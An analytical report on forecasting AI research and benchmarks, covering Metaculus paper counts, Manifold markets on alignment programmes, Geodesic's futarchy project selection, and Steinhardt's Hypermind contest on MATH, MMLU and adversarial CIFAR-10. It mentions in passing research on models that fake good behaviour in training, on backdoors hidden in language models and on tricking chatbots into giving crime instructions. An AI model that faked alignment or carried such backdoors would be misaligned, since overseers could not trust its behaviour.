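Since the questions ran in parallel, the project could have compared Metaculus' users with Hypermind's on identical questions, which would have helped funders choose where to buy forecasts. But Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts. Servan-Schreiber told ActuIA in 2021 that Hypermind would publish its crowd's forecasts that April, but the company does not appear to have published any account of their accuracy, though its reading list, *Learn more about the science of collective intelligence*, includes research on disease outbreaks and French government bonds. Hypermind's next AI contest, for Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, is much better documented in public sources.

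## Forecasting research lines: paper counts, citation counts and markets on research programmes

The 2021 tournaments also included questions on how many papers researchers would post on particular subjects. A safety researcher will probably spend years on one research line, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), so she would like to know whether many others are about to join her. It is less clear how she should use the answer, because a growing line offers collaborators, software and jobs, but other people will do much of the work whether or not she joins. A student choosing a first project probably benefits from having others in the field, while someone who can already work alone may contribute more on a neglected problem.

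Organisers can measure whether a research line grows by counting the papers posted, counting the citations those papers receive, or naming someone to judge the line's achievements later. Paper counts are by far the easiest to resolve, but they are a poor measure of the work's quality. A named judge can assess quality, but traders must then predict the judge's opinion.

### Paper counts

Metaculus counted papers on arXiv, a free website where most AI researchers post their work, often before a journal or conference has accepted it. Its question *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* covered the six months to 14 June 2021 and drew 84 forecasters. Metaculus asked the same question about the year to 14 January 2022, which drew 39 forecasters, and about the two years to 14 February 2023, which drew 31.

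| Period | Crowd's median | Papers posted | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months to June 2021 | 287 | 260 | 10% too high |
| One year to January 2022 | 583 | 560 | 4% too high |
| Two years to February 2023 | 1,464 | 1,211 | 21% too high |

The crowd's one-year forecast missed by 23 papers, which is about as good as a forecast can be. If papers arrive independently, a count of n varies by roughly √n through chance alone, or 24 papers for a count of 560. The two-year forecast missed by 253, about seven times the chance variation. Papers actually cluster before conference deadlines, so the true variation is larger, but hardly by enough to explain the two-year miss.

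The crowd seems to have expected too much growth. Its one-year and two-year medians imply about 880 papers in the second year, about 50 per cent more than in the first. Researchers actually posted about 650, an increase of 16 per cent. These figures are approximate because the two periods start a month apart. Prieto found that the crowd also overestimated paper counts on other subjects, so it probably wasn't especially optimistic about safety.

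A simple trend would have been more accurate than the crowd over two years. Assuming that papers would keep arriving at the pace of the first six months, with no growth, gives forecasts of 520 for the year and 1,040 for the two years, which are 7 and 14 per cent too low. The crowd was more accurate over one year, though. Any assumed growth between zero and 40 per cent a year would have beaten the crowd on the two-year question. Nobody could have applied exactly this rule, because both questions closed before the six months were over, but forecasters could have counted the papers posted up to then.

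The crowd put half its probability between 497 and 689 for the year and between 1,184 and 1,763 for the two years. Both results fell within these ranges, though the second only just did.

A longer Metaculus question, on the total from 2021 through 2026, is due to resolve on 31 December 2026. Forecasting closed in February 2025 with a median of 7,121 from 79 people. If the count for 2021 was about 560, the total would reach 7,121 with growth of 30 per cent a year. Growth of 16 per cent, the rate between the first two years, would give about 5,000, which is still within the middle half of the crowd's distribution (4,700 to 10,150 shortly before forecasting closed).

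That range is surprisingly wide, probably because many forecasters had not revised their answers. Four of the six years were over by then, and with growth of 30 per cent a year, the papers already posted would make up about half of the final total.

Old forecasts may also explain why some of the long-range medians don't fit together. Metaculus users expected 34,800 papers on reinforcement learning (training by reward) from January 2021 to the start of 2027, and 49,800 from December 2020 to the start of 2031. The difference is 15,000 papers for the last four years, or 3,750 a year, down from an average of about 5,800 a year before that. The two questions probably had different forecasters, and nobody had a reason to check one against the other, though a few people may have expected annual output to fall by a third. A funder planning a programme around either number would want to see both.

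Forecasting questions that cover the same dates are the most useful for choosing between research lines. The crowd expected 8,430 papers on multi-modal learning, which combines text with images or sound, over the ten years to February 2031. For safety, interpretability and explainability together, the Metaculus median is 14,500 papers over the same period, with a 50% chance of between 8,374 and 23,400.

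The safety count combines work that a safety researcher would want to separate. A paper that explains an X-ray classifier to doctors counts the same as one that looks for signs of deception inside a language model, so the total could double because hospitals had started buying image classifiers. Researchers can also easily inflate the count by splitting one study into two papers or adding a fashionable word to an abstract, and most who do so will never have heard of the forecasting question.

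Asking about a share of papers instead of a total controls for the general growth of the field. Manifold's *Will interpretability be commonplace in physics papers relying on machine learning by* set the threshold at 80 per cent of the physics and astronomy papers that mention machine learning in their title or abstract. To count, a paper had to use a method that is interpretable by design, or spend at least a paragraph and a figure on explaining its model. Somebody has to read a sample of papers to resolve the question, which is more work than running a search, but the answer gives some evidence of what physicists do.

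### Why paper counts are easier to forecast than records

Prieto cites an earlier review of Metaculus' AI questions, from July 2021, which also found paper counts unusually predictable. The reviewer took the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. Sixteen of the resolved questions had numerical answers with a clear bearing on the speed or safety of AI progress. The crowd showed no bias in either direction, as eight answers came out faster or less safe than it expected and eight slower or safer. But only two of the 16 answers, both paper counts, fell inside the middle half of the forecast, where a calibrated crowd would expect eight. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 times.

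The reviewer explained that a forecaster can predict a paper count fairly closely by extending the trend. For another question, forecasters had to predict how many supercomputers would pass a certain speed on Graph500, a ranking of machines by how fast they search large networks. This required predicting both how fast the machines would be and whether their owners would keep submitting results. Paper counts are also statistically easier to predict than benchmark records, because a count adds up hundreds of separate decisions and no single team can change it much, whereas a record is a maximum that one team can raise a long way in an afternoon.

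The same review looked at 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the crowd were calibrated, a total that low would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. This figure, too, assumes that the questions are independent, but AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together. The reviewer called the result weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress.

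Prieto found the opposite for benchmark scores in mid-2021. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because some developments failed to happen for mundane reasons. Nobody had tried the task, or a team had met the technical standard but had not submitted the result to a journal, which the rule required. Unresolved questions are another problem. The person who wrote many of the overdue AI questions told the reviewer that up to 40 of them would be resolved within weeks, but 18 months later this had not happened.

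### Citations

Citation counts come closer than paper counts to measuring whether anyone uses a piece of research, but people have rarely forecast them. According to Prieto, every question about research output in the Metaculus tournament was about the number of papers. Hypermind ran the questions in parallel, so those in its "research trends" theme were probably about paper counts too. No public forecast of citations to a safety research line appears to have resolved.

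The nearest examples concern single papers. On Manifold, a play-money site where anyone can open a market, a user asked whether any paper that used Manifold's data would have 100 citations on Google Scholar by the end of 2025. The market would resolve NO unless someone pointed to such a paper. A closer case is *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025), in which Geodesic, a new AI safety organisation, opened markets on its own possible projects. One question was whether a project's paper would receive at least ten citations within a year of appearing online. The projects began in December 2025 and had nine months to produce a paper, so some of these markets could stay open until September 2027.

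Citations should be harder to forecast than paper counts, because a few papers collect most of them. If 99 papers in a research line receive ten citations each and one receives 2,000, that one paper supplies two thirds of the total. Forecasting the line's citations then mostly means forecasting whether it will produce a famous paper, which is hard. The number of papers that reach ten citations would be steadier, and for most purposes it would be a better measure of how well the line is doing.

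Citations also come late, because other researchers have to read a paper, do their own work and write it up before they can cite it. A count taken after a year therefore mostly reflects how quickly the paper became known. A citation doesn't necessarily mean approval, and a paper whose main claim turns out to be false may receive dozens of citations from researchers who refute it.

Much of the work that AI safety researchers value has appeared as posts on discussion sites. In Manifold's *In 2025, what 2019-2022 work of AI safety will I think was*, Jacob Pfau asked which work from those years he would later judge most significant. The market lists nine works by name, and six of them link to posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Such posts may never enter a citation database, so a funder who ranked research lines by citations would favour those whose researchers write conventional papers.

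A determined team could also reach ten citations by citing its own work. Four researchers who each write three further papers can supply twelve, even if nobody else cites the project. A reader of Geodesic's announcement raised a similar worry about another of its measures, the number of upvotes a project's post would get on LessWrong. The reader argued that if such measures became common, people would learn to exploit the voting system and the quality of the site would suffer. Geodesic replied that its mentors gained no more from the votes than any writer does, and that traders who had bet on a low number would have a reason to push the other way. The second argument works fairly well for votes, because traders can downvote a post, but it fails for citations because traders can't remove them.

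### Wentworth's proposal

John Wentworth, who does mathematical research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argued for asking about research lines more directly in *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* (2022). He listed the predictions that would guide his daily work: which recent interpretability papers would look correct and valuable in a year or two, whether an abstract theory would ever be useful for real systems, and whether somebody else would prove a conjecture if he didn't. He summarized these as what he would later wish he had paid more attention to and what he would wish he had dropped sooner.

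He then looked at Manifold and found almost nothing of the kind. Nearly all the AI markets were about timelines, the dates by which AI systems would reach some level of ability. He advised question writers to picture a researcher's or grantmaker's working day and ask which predictions would be most useful. He thought anyone who came up with "yet another operationalization of timelines" had probably gone wrong.

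For example, suppose a researcher gives line A a 30 per cent chance of producing something important and line B 25 per cent. Without a market on B, she picks A. She thinks a well-informed market on B is equally likely to show 10 or 40 per cent. If it shows 10, she stays with A, and if it shows 40, she switches. Her average chance of success is then (0.30 + 0.40)/2 = 0.35, five percentage points higher than without the market. If the market could only show 22 or 28 per cent, she would pick A either way and the market would not improve her chance.

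By the same reasoning, a timelines market helps her only if its forecast could lead her to choose B over A. It sometimes can, for example if A would take much longer than B. Wentworth thought further timeline questions had stopped being useful some time ago, at least for people who already followed the subject. His argument is a good reason not to open more timeline markets, but a weaker reason to have none at all.

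In the comments on Wentworth's post, a member of Manifold's staff suggested that timeline markets could make it common knowledge that AI was advancing fast. Wentworth answered that most people neither trust prediction markets nor look at them. Another reader cited the well-known criticism that Metaculus's incentives and users do not always produce careful answers. Wentworth accepted that this might matter later, but thought the shortage of relevant questions was the bigger constraint for now.

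Readers also suggested existing markets as examples of what he wanted. One was about understanding the insides of AI models, which he called mildly useful because if others were going to solve that problem, he could work on something that complemented it. Another, about total spending on alignment, did not help him because he already knew roughly how easy it was to get money.

A harder problem is that the people involved want different kinds of questions. According to one commenter, casual traders like questions they can understand, serious forecasters like precise ones, and researchers like those that resemble their daily work. Researchers and perhaps casual traders would like "Will this theory turn out to matter?", but serious forecasters would want to know who decides whether it did.

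### Markets on research programmes

Wentworth proposed that the researcher decide the outcome. He hoped that a few people new to the field would write down questions about how they would rank various lines of research in some years' time, promise to answer them, and open a market on each. A reader with the username tailcalled responded within days by opening markets on several research programmes.

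In the market *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved*, tailcalled promised to decide after four years, on 20 October 2026, whether the programme had produced any important good results since the market opened. The description gives tailcalled's background and opinion at the time, which was that the programme had got stuck. It also says that tailcalled would probably consult respected researchers such as Wentworth or Steven Byrnes unless the answer was obvious. Wentworth started the Natural Abstractions programme and Byrnes the one on brain-like AGI, so each could end up advising on his own work.

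Accrue's *Manifold Creator* gives the prices in June 2026, when all of these markets were still open:

| Programme | Main idea | Traders | Chance of an important result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief State Geometry | Language models represent their beliefs about what produces the text in regular geometric patterns | 24 | 24% |
| Brain-Like AGI | Prepare for AI that learns and acts on the same principles as the human brain | 20 | 22% |
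| Shard Theory | Training gives a system many small drives, each active in certain situations | 22 | 14% |
| Natural Abstractions | Any good learner arrives at the same simple concepts for describing the world | 31 | 13% |
| Infrabayesianism | A theory of rational choice for agents whose hypotheses cannot capture the whole world | 22 | 10% |

The probabilities add up to 0.83, so traders expected fewer than one of the five programmes to satisfy tailcalled. That low total reflects both how often traders expect theoretical safety research to pay off and how hard they think tailcalled is to impress, and a funder can't separate the two using the prices. One trader who was considering a large bet against Natural Abstractions wanted to talk to tailcalled first about how the programme looked these days. That conversation could help the trader predict tailcalled's judgement, but it wouldn't add to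 anyone's knowledge of natural abstractions.

The price of the Natural Abstractions market fell from 27 per cent in September 2024 to 13 per cent in June 2026. This need not be bad news for the programme, because the price should fall as the time left for a result runs out. If the 27 per cent had reflected a steady chance of a result over the remaining 25 months, it would have fallen to about 5 per cent by June 2026 without one. The price may have stayed above that because some traders thought existing work might already qualify. It may equally be that few people were watching, since the market had attracted only 31 traders in nearly four years. One user who had put in extra play money to attract traders complained that it had not worked, and considered pushing the price to an extreme to see whether anybody would react.

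Another trader asked what would happen if the researchers learned something important and moved on to a different approach. In tailcalled's view, finding a good new direction would count unless it was unrelated to the original programme, and the researchers themselves could say whether it was related. This ruling is fair and probably the only workable one, because research programmes change over four years and a rule that excluded every change of direction would leave out much of their value.

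Other market creators tried to make resolution less subjective. Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* concerns the Alignment Research Center's attempt to formalise arguments that are convincing without being proofs. According to its description, the market would resolve YES if the research produced a scalable technique for noticing when a model reaches its usual answer by an unusual route, or if Paul Christiano, the centre's founder, publicly stated that the research had substantially advanced alignment. It would resolve NO if a technique worked in toy settings but missed backdoors hidden in Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The creator also promised not to bet. Careful criteria do not by themselves attract traders who know the subject, however, and by September 2025 the market had attracted only five traders and stood at 26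 per cent.

Traders in Pfau's market bet on which work he would rank first, so he doesn't have to set an absolute standard for what counts as "important". Ranking is easier, and it suits someone dividing a fixed amount of time. In December 2024 the market price implied a 15 per cent chance for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on getting a model to reveal what it knows, and 14 per cent for *Discovering Agents*, which defines when a system counts as an agent. The market had 11 traders.

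Research markets have worked better in psychology and economics, where researchers have used them with some success to forecast whether published experiments would replicate. A statistical test agreed beforehand resolves those questions within months, and many people in the field know enough to trade. By contrast, few people know enough to judge infrabayesianism, and most of them work on it. Language models that predict research results might eventually help with the shortage of traders, but not with choosing who resolves the market.

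### Letting a market choose the projects

A market price can also affect the research programme it forecasts, because if researchers see a low price and leave, the low forecast comes true. In its September 2025 experiment, Geodesic dealt with this by asking what would happen if it chose a given project. Robin Hanson calls this kind of decision-making futarchy. The organiser opens a market on each option, picks the option with the best forecast, and cancels all trades on the others, so traders win or lose only on the chosen option.

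Geodesic had nine project proposals, in three groups, for a mentoring programme in Cambridge, and used Manifold markets to choose one from each group. Traders bet on whether each project would produce a LessWrong post with at least 50 upvotes, whether that post would reach 150, and whether the project would lead to a paper. They also bet on whether a top conference would accept the paper and whether it would get ten citations. Geodesic averaged the probabilities to rank the projects.

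A trader spotted a flaw in the averaging. The questions about acceptance and citations applied only if a paper existed, so their prices were conditional on there being one. Compare two imaginary projects on the last three questions:

| | Paper appears | Accepted, if it appears | Ten citations, if it appears | Average | Average of the overall chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 53% |
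| Project B | 20% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 20% |

Project B wins under Geodesic's rule, although it will probably produce nothing. The last column shows each conditional price multiplied by the chance of a paper, and there A is far ahead. Geodesic agreed that B would win but kept the rule, because anyone could check it by quick addition and because most small teams can finish some sort of paper in nine months. That defence is reasonable for these projects, but a funder choosing among riskier ones should multiply by the chance of a paper.

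Another reader asked whether Geodesic would make some of its choices at random, because a conditional price can reflect the reasons for a choice as well as its effects. If traders expect Geodesic to pick a doubtful project only when good news about it arrives just before the deadline, they will price the project as if that news had arrived, and it will look better than it is. Geodesic declined to randomise because its options were similar and the mentors, who knew most about them, were also trading.

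The markets chose a study of whether models that fake good behaviour in training keep their original goals, a study of how well language models can monitor their own internal states, and a study of whether models can learn to behave well only on tasks that humans can check. Geodesic believed this was the first public use of futarchy to pick concrete research projects. There was at least a small forerunner: niplav and Claude (2024), in *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, scored markets on two randomised experiments that niplav, another LessWrong user, had gone on to run. (Claude is Anthropic's language model.)

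Geodesic cancelled the markets on the six projects it turned down. Once the markets on the other three resolve, the results will show whether traders forecast those projects well, but not whether the rejected projects would have done better. Geodesic could have made that comparison possible by also running one or two of the rejected projects, chosen at random.

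## The Berkeley contest on Hypermind: mathematics, exam and robustness benchmarks

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid for a Hypermind contest about AI progress over the next four years. The contest had six questions, each in four versions, one for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt discussed the early forecasts that August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), on his blog Bounded Regret. People could enter until the end of September.

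Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, with more of the money going to the later years. Prizes across the six questions totaled $3,000 for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025. Between 60 and 70 people forecast each benchmark, so the average entrant could earn only about $8 per question for 2022.

### The benchmarks and the computing questions

MATH is a collection of problems from contests for strong high-school students. A model has to produce each answer without a list of options. For example, a problem might be to count the different arrangements of the letters in BANANA (there are 60). The developers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One student who disliked mathematics solved eight, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. The best model in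 2021 solved 6.9 per cent of the benchmark.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. A physics question might be whether a satellite takes 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as long to circle the Earth if it is four times as far from the Earth's centre (the answer is 8). Random guessing scores 25 per cent on average. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, puts expert level at 89.8 per cent, the score of someone who matched the top 5 per cent of human test takers in every subject.

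CIFAR-10 is a set of very small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks. In the adversarial version, an attacker makes small changes to each photograph to fool the model. The model might then label a frog as a truck, even though the picture still looks like a frog to a person. A model's score is the percentage of altered photographs it labels correctly. This was the contest's only measure of robustness, which matters for safety because people may deliberately feed misleading inputs to an AI system.

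Something Something v2 is a collection of short video clips in which people do simple things with everyday objects. A model has to name the action, for example by distinguishing between someone picking up a cup and someone only pretending to. A single frame is often not enough, so the model has to follow the movement.

The other two questions were about computing power. One compared the largest machine-learning experiments in China and the United States. The largest American experiment was then about six times the size of the largest Chinese one, but the crowd expected China to be ahead by 2025. The other question was about how much computing power organisations would use. The crowd was fairly confident that the largest experiments would keep doubling in size about every three and a half months, which would make them more than 10,000 times larger after four years. Eli Lifland, an experienced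 forecaster who entered the contest, doubted this because he thought companies could not keep raising their spending that fast. Steinhardt left both questions out of his evaluations, so neither has a public score.

### The first year

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
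| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90 per cent credible intervals. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see two or more results fall outside its intervals about one time in twenty. But the MATH and MMLU questions were not independent, because better language models raise both scores. The other two results, on video and image benchmarks, were also some way from the centre of the crowd's distributions, but the crowd had given those regions a reasonable amount of probability.

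The MATH forecast was by far the worst. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered even a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. Their medians for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 21, 31 and 52 per cent, so the 2022 result almost matched their forecast for 2025.

Google set the record with a language model called Minerva. Google built it by further training an existing model, PaLM, on scientific papers and web pages, keeping the formulas that earlier collections of web text had often lost. Minerva writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Google also had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. This works because correct attempts tend to agree on one answer, while wrong attempts are spread over many.

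The forecasters had some reason to expect slow progress. MATH's developers had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and thought substantial progress would need better algorithms. Minerva was a very large model, but Google had also changed its training data and how it produced answers.

Google published the score on 30 June 2022, the day of the question's deadline. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. If Google had waited until July, the crowd's forecast would have been almost twice the result, because the previous record seems to have been 6.9 per cent. Steinhardt might then have reported that forecasters expected too much progress in mathematics. The crowd's underestimate of progress would have shown up only a year later, for which it had forecast 21 per cent. Records often stay flat for a while and then jump, so the result on one date is poor evidence of whether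 a crowd is too optimistic.

### Why the crowd missed

Hypermind's interface is partly to blame, because it capped the standard deviation of entrants' forecasts. The cap varied between questions for no obvious reason. Lifland wanted wider forecasts on most questions than the cap allowed, and in his notes on MMLU he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???"

The cap could explain the MMLU miss but hardly the MATH one. A bell curve centred on 57.1 would need a standard deviation of about 6.3 points (10.4 divided by 1.645) to put the MMLU result of 67.5 at the edge of its 90 per cent interval. That is a plausible width for a forecast a year ahead. Lifland thought there was a 40 per cent chance that his interval would have contained the MMLU result if he had been free to widen it.

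On MATH, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 23 points. A bell curve that wide, centred on 12.7, would put 29 per cent of its probability on scores below zero, so raising the cap would not have been enough. Forecasters needed to combine several curves, as Metaculus allowed. A forecaster could then have put 80 per cent of her probability close to 12 and spread the other 20 per cent evenly between 10 and 80, in case a laboratory found a method that worked. That would have given a score above 50 about a 9 per cent chance. Lifland said he would have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined curves, but he was 90 per cent sure that 50.3 would still have been above his 95th percentile. He had not used the full width that Hypermind allowed on that question.

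The prizes may also have hurt the forecasts, because a fixed pool discourages people from sharing their reasoning, just as prizes by rank do. Lifland found very little discussion on the question pages, though he posted links to his own reasoning. But more sharing might not have helped. Lifland expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the speed of progress, so anyone he convinced would have moved further from the truth.

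The entrants also may not have been very good. Anyone could enter, although Planned Obsolescence calls the entrants superforecasters. Steinhardt suggested that the small prizes might have put off the best forecasters. But Lifland badly underestimated both MATH and MMLU, even though he ranked first on INFER, another forecasting site, where about 50 professionals had competed in 2021. He still came 70th of the 146 entrants in the contest's first year, slightly better than average, which shows how widely the others shared his mistakes.

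Steinhardt's second check was a separate forecast of MATH performance in 2026, for which he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI. The group used Elicit, which put no limits on the shape of the distribution. It gave only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than 50.3 per cent, the score Minerva reached in 2022. The Hypermind crowd's median for 2025 was 52 per cent, so the cheap, open contest was closer to the truth than the hand-picked group. The two checks overlap somewhat, because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety.

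Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. In 2021 he had been surprised that the crowd expected 52 per cent on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have included 50 per cent. He thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond models' abilities. This evidence is anecdotal, since hardly any researchers had written down forecasts.

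The best explanation is probably that nearly everyone paid too much attention to MATH itself and too little to progress on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3 per cent to 49 per cent within a year of the benchmark's release, a jump very close in size to the one on MATH, which took 16 months. Models had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, in about a year and a half. Lifland later said that one of his mistakes was giving too little weight to other benchmarks, and another was underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had drawn so many of them to the field. Only a few teams had tried MATH by the summer of 2021, so its low record was weak evidence that the problems were hard for language models.

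Partly because of the MATH result, Lifland raised his estimate of the chance that AI would transform the world by 2036 from a little over 10 per cent to about 20 per cent, and moved the date by which he gave this about an even chance from 2060 to about 2050. He described his method of updating as brittle, because he was reacting to how surprised he felt and had no clear model of which abilities were still missing. He also warned against relying too much on a few benchmarks, since the 2021 review of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence that forecasters overestimated progress.

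### Did robustness fall behind?

Steinhardt based his worry that safety was falling behind capability on adversarial CIFAR-10, the only benchmark where progress was slower than forecast. If he was right in general, safety researchers have less time and are making less progress than they expected.

The contest gives very little support for such a broad conclusion. The robustness result was 3.8 points below the forecast but still within a plausible part of the distribution, so the shortfall could easily have been chance. If only one of the four benchmarks was going to fall short, there was a one in four chance that it would be the robustness benchmark.

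The crowd greatly underestimated progress on both language benchmarks, but its forecasts for both vision benchmarks were off by less than four points, one too low and the other too high. The gap may therefore have been between language and vision, not between capability and safety. To separate the two explanations, Steinhardt would have needed a robustness benchmark for language models, such as a test of how often people can trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a crime.

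Progress can also fall short of a forecast because the forecast was too high. The crowd had no special knowledge of adversarial robustness and may have extended an earlier period of quick gains. Resistance to tiny changes in pixels is a narrow part of safety, and a model could do very well on this test and still lie to its users.

Steinhardt's worry that safety was not keeping up may well have been right, and none of this shows otherwise. Forecasting safety and capability side by side, as he did, is a sensible way to find out, but it needs perhaps a dozen benchmarks of each kind and several years of results. His next evaluation covered only MATH and MMLU, so he never published a second result for robustness.

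### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt encouraged other researchers to register forecasts for June 2023. He posted his own first, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (July 2022), after an hour's discussion with his research group. Metaculus had opened questions that month with the same rules as Hypermind's, including *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). Under the MATH rule, a score counted if it appeared in a paper or an official announcement from a laboratory, even if outsiders could not use the model. Steinhardt was to decide unclear cases, and he admitted that it was "a bit sketchy" to be both forecaster and judge.

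He approached the MATH question in three ways. The first was to extend the trend. He calculated that the record had risen by 2.9 points a month, which would take it from 50.3 to about 85 by June 2023. But on other benchmarks slower progress had usually followed a big first jump, so he guessed that the pace would drop to 60 per cent of its earlier rate, which gave an estimate of 71.

He also listed the improvements that a laboratory could still make to Minerva and estimated what each would add. A better way of choosing among the model's many attempts at a problem could easily add 8 points and perhaps as many as 25, because the attempts often included a correct solution. More training on mathematics might add 5. Better step-by-step reasoning, a larger model and a better-trained starting model could each add a few more. He expected a gain of about 21 points if a large organisation seriously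 tried, which again gave 71. Both estimates depend on rough guesses, so their close agreement is less impressive than it looks.

Finally, he estimated the chance of almost no progress. He counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^−1.7, or 18 per cent. He guessed that important papers on mathematical reasoning appear at a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a chance of none of e^−1.1, or 33 per cent. If models and papers arrived independently, the chance of neither would be 6 per cent. He raised this to 12 per cent because they tend to arrive together, and because a laboratory might release a new model without testing it on MATH or without using Minerva's methods.

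Combining these gave him a median of 71, which he raised to 73 when he saw that Metaculus was at 74. His 10th percentile was 55 and his 90th was 90, a much wider range than Hypermind's entrants had used a year earlier.

For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that different models were good at different subjects. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5 per cent but scored only 54.9 on science and mathematics. Minerva scored 75.0 on those subjects, which make up 19 of MMLU's 57. A model with the strengths of both would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and reach 74.2. Steinhardt expected other easy improvements and the general trend to raise the score further, so he chose a median of 82.

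| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus's median, July 2022 | 74% | About 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's median for MMLU was lower than the score two existing models could have reached together. Steinhardt pointed this out at the time, and entrants had four more weeks to revise their forecasts. GPT-4 then scored 86.4, and the result fell far outside the crowd's distribution for the second year in a row. The crowd did much better on MATH, where its distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result. He thought the crowd had beaten him on that question.

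A forecaster who had entered the contest suggested that its traders were less well informed than those elsewhere. He recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record next to each question, which may have led people who knew little about AI to forecast low numbers. He also asked whether the crowd forecast still included forecasts from the previous year that people had not updated, in which case some of the error came from people who had stopped paying attention.

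Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate contest held in 2022. Hypermind's crowd came last. The middle of this ranking is provisional because the 2022 tournament had no questions about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its participants' forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus's forecasts from August 2023. For example, Metaculus gave a 25 per cent chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 5 per cent chance. The comparison is reasonable because Metaculus had a year's more information, but it measures agreement with another forecast rather than accuracy.

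The top of the ranking is based on two questions about similar benchmarks, and depends on when Metaculus's forecasts were made. On MATH, Metaculus's last displayed forecast for June 2023 had a median of 76.3, with half its probability between 70.7 and 79.5. The result of 69.6 was just below that range, so the crowd had moved away from the answer since July 2022. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a final median of 86.6 on MMLU, which was almost exactly right. But OpenAI had published GPT-4's score in March 2023, so forecasters who updated after that could use the published result. Steinhardt was therefore right to compare the forecasts from the previous summer.

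Experts did better than generalists in this ranking, the reverse of Steinhardt's impression a year earlier. He thought this might be partly because experts who choose to register forecasts are more likely to be right. He guessed that effort also played a part, since he had based his low opinion of experts on hallway remarks, whereas the experts in the tournament gave formal forecasts and could win a little money.

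### Was Steinhardt right for the right reasons?

The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Two good forecasts could be luck, so he also compared his published reasons with what had raised the scores. This comparison is useful to safety researchers because someone who knows why models are improving can apply that knowledge to other abilities.

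The record on MATH came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper in which OpenAI adapted GPT-4 to mathematics. Steinhardt divided the improvement over Minerva roughly as follows:

- 4 points because GPT-4 had a better balance between its size and the amount of text in its training.
- 5 points because it was larger.
- 2 points because OpenAI had trained it on more data.
- 8 points from training on the model's own correct solutions, written out step by step.
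- 1 point lost because OpenAI used less mathematical text in the final stage of training.

These add up to 18, about a point less than the actual rise of 19.3. The individual figures are guesses, since OpenAI had not revealed GPT-4's size or training data. The largest is especially uncertain, because OpenAI had trained on those solutions only to make the model's answers easier to split into steps. As evidence, Steinhardt cited a similar technique that had raised another model's score on easier problems from 74 to 82 per cent.

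Most of the items resemble something on his 2022 list, but he had forgotten that newer models would have more training data and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. The biggest item on his list was a better way to choose among many attempts. OpenAI found one, and it added about 10 points, but that score didn't count because the model had trained on data that the rule excluded. Some Metaculus users may have expected the higher score to count, which would explain why the site's median ended up above the result.

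On MMLU, Steinhardt had expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work aimed at the benchmark. He was right, as GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test. He had also expected better step-by-step reasoning to help. It probably would have, but nobody had formally reported an MMLU score that used it.

### Do calculators count?

In August 2023, soon after the second round resolved, researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 able to write and run Python programs had scored 84.3 per cent on MATH. A reader mentioned this to Steinhardt, and a dispute began about whether such a score should count.

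One of MATH's developers argued against letting models use calculators on the benchmark. Many of its problems come from contests that ban calculators, and the students whose scores served as a comparison had worked by hand. A computer can also make a hard problem trivial. Finding how many numbers below 1,000 have a square that ends in 44 takes some thought, but a program can try them all. Writing such a program shows that a model can set up a search, but shows much less about how well it reasons. The developer had no objection to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams it draws on allow them.

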